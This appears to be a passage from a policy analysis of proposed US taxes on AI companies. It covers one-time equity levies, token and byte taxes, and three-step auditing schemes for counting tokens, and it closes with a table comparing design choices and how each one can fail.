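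Britain's experience gives investors some reason to doubt that a temporary tax will end on schedule. In 2022 the government introduced a 25% levy on oil and gas producers' profits and said it would end by December 2025. By the end of 2024, governments of both main parties had extended it, eventually to 2030, and the rate had reached 38%. But no later government repeated the windfall tax that Britain imposed in 1997 on the utilities it had privatised. Its supporters had argued that the state sold the companies too cheaply, which could happen only once.

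The justification for Sanders's levy could apply again to every new model. The findings in S. 4825 describe AI as a public resource that gets its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, which future models will also use. The levy is also one-time only for each company, so a start-up founded next year would know from the beginning that it would lose half of its shares when its AI receipts passed $200 million. For its founders, the levy is an ordinary tax that can discourage them from starting the company.

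Congress can't easily make a credible promise never to repeat a levy, because a later Congress can repeal any law. California's new ban on taxing financial assets is stronger because only voters can undo it. Some countries sign contracts with mining companies that fix the companies' taxes for decades, and the federal government could try something similar with AI developers. A levy might even reassure investors if it settled the argument over who should own AI. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies, though that doesn't mean he would accept a 50% levy.

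### Counting tokens

Casar argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already track how much customers use their products to know what to charge. This is true of customers who pay by the token. But a tax on tokens would give developers a reason to undercount them, which billing by the token does not. Irwin and colleagues consider a company that overcharges its users while reporting fewer tokens to the government.

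A tax on the bill avoids most of this problem. If a customer pays $1 for tokens and the tax is 10%, the developer owes 10 cents however many tokens the customer received. The token count still matters when nobody pays separately for the AI, as with free chatbots, in-house use and AI built into another product.

Suppose a company sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month and attributes $5 of the price to AI. A 3% tax on AI revenue comes to 15 cents. If the tokens the customer used would have sold for $12 on their own, the 2% token tax in Casar's bill comes to 24 cents. Under the "larger of" rule, the company owes the 24 cents. This limits how much it can save by understating AI's share of a bundle's price, if someone can check the tokens.

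Tokens are not a standard unit, because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a sentence in one language may take many more than its translation. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for model families and languages. Senator Kelly's bill uses bytes instead. Leahey (2026) observed that it puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. A two-megabyte picture would count as 200 units, while a one-page proof that took a model an hour to find would count as less than one. A company could also reduce its tax by compressing the data, unless the rules prevented this. The size of a file also shows little about who benefits from AI, although *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) presents the bill as a way to make the companies that benefit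 most contribute.

Many models also generate long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees. If a model produces 9,500 hidden tokens and a 500-token answer, a developer that reports only half of the hidden tokens cuts its reported total from 10,000 to 5,250. Some developers charge for hidden tokens, so their bills provide a partial check, but an outsider who sees only the answer cannot confirm the total.

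### Three steps of auditing

Under Irwin and colleagues' proposal, the cloud provider that runs a model would log its token use and compare it with what the developer reported. If the provider could not verify the count, the developer would pay a "norm" rate based on the average token use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. If that failed too, auditors would inspect how the model generated its answers, which would require access to the developer's secrets.

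The first two steps do not work yet. A developer can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the smallest count, or run a cheaper model than the one it claims to be running. Irwin and colleagues propose research on hidden statistical marks in a model's output, ways to estimate hidden reasoning from questions and answers, and secure areas of chips that could confirm what the chip has run. They accept that, for now, only the intrusive third step would be reliable. This is hard to reconcile with their "high" rating for how easily a government could audit a token tax.

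The norm rate could also penalize efficiency gains. Suppose the average model of some type uses 2,000 tokens per answer, and a developer finds a way to use only 1,000. Its low count would look like cheating, so it would have to either pay tax on 2,000 tokens until officials updated the norm or show auditors its new method to prove that the saving was real. A developer whose method was a valuable secret might prefer to overpay.

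A developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud provider to check its records. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but a company such as Google would then be checking its own records. Wyden's plan to estimate the tax from a data centre's costs is cruder but easier to enforce, because inspectors can compare the accounts with electricity bills and equipment orders. If the tax covers only AI, the plan still has to separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI-related when those results later help to train a model.

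The largest gap is businesses that run open-weight models on their own chips, because this use creates no sale and no log at a cloud provider. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. The register would miss small models that run on ordinary computers.

More customers would use this gap at a higher tax rate. A bank that spends $50 million a year on a commercial model would save $1.5 million by avoiding a 3% tax, which might not pay for the engineers it would need to run a model itself. At 30%, it would save $15 million. A low rate therefore limits avoidance without monitoring chips, and keeps customers with the developers whose research they help fund.

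A government that mainly wants to protect research could leave out many of these rules, because in-house experiments are among the uses it would most want to exempt and among the hardest to count. A tax on what customers pay, with a simple rule for bundles, would not cover free services or self-hosted models, but it would require no access to a developer's secrets.

| Design choice | What it protects | Main failure |
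|---|---|---|
| Research exclusion | Universities, and in-house experiments if it covers companies | Developers relabel product work as research |
| Nonprofit exclusion | Charities and academic testers | Depends on legal status, not on the value of the work |
| Business exemption | Research at companies that use AI | Leaves out most AI that replaces workers |
| Threshold, then tax on all revenue | Small companies | Gives companies near the threshold a reason to stop growing |
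| Threshold, then tax on the excess | Small and growing companies | No help to frontier research |
| Training-compute threshold | Developers of small models | Developers build capable models with less training |
| Delay or phase-in | Existing contracts and research close to paying off | Companies rush sales and releases |
| Rate tied to unemployment | Developers, if AI destroys few jobs | Can rise in a recession that AI did not cause |
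| One-time levy | Later research, if investors believe the promise | Investors expect another levy |
| Token audits | Revenue from free, bundled and in-house use | Reliable checks need access to developers' secrets |
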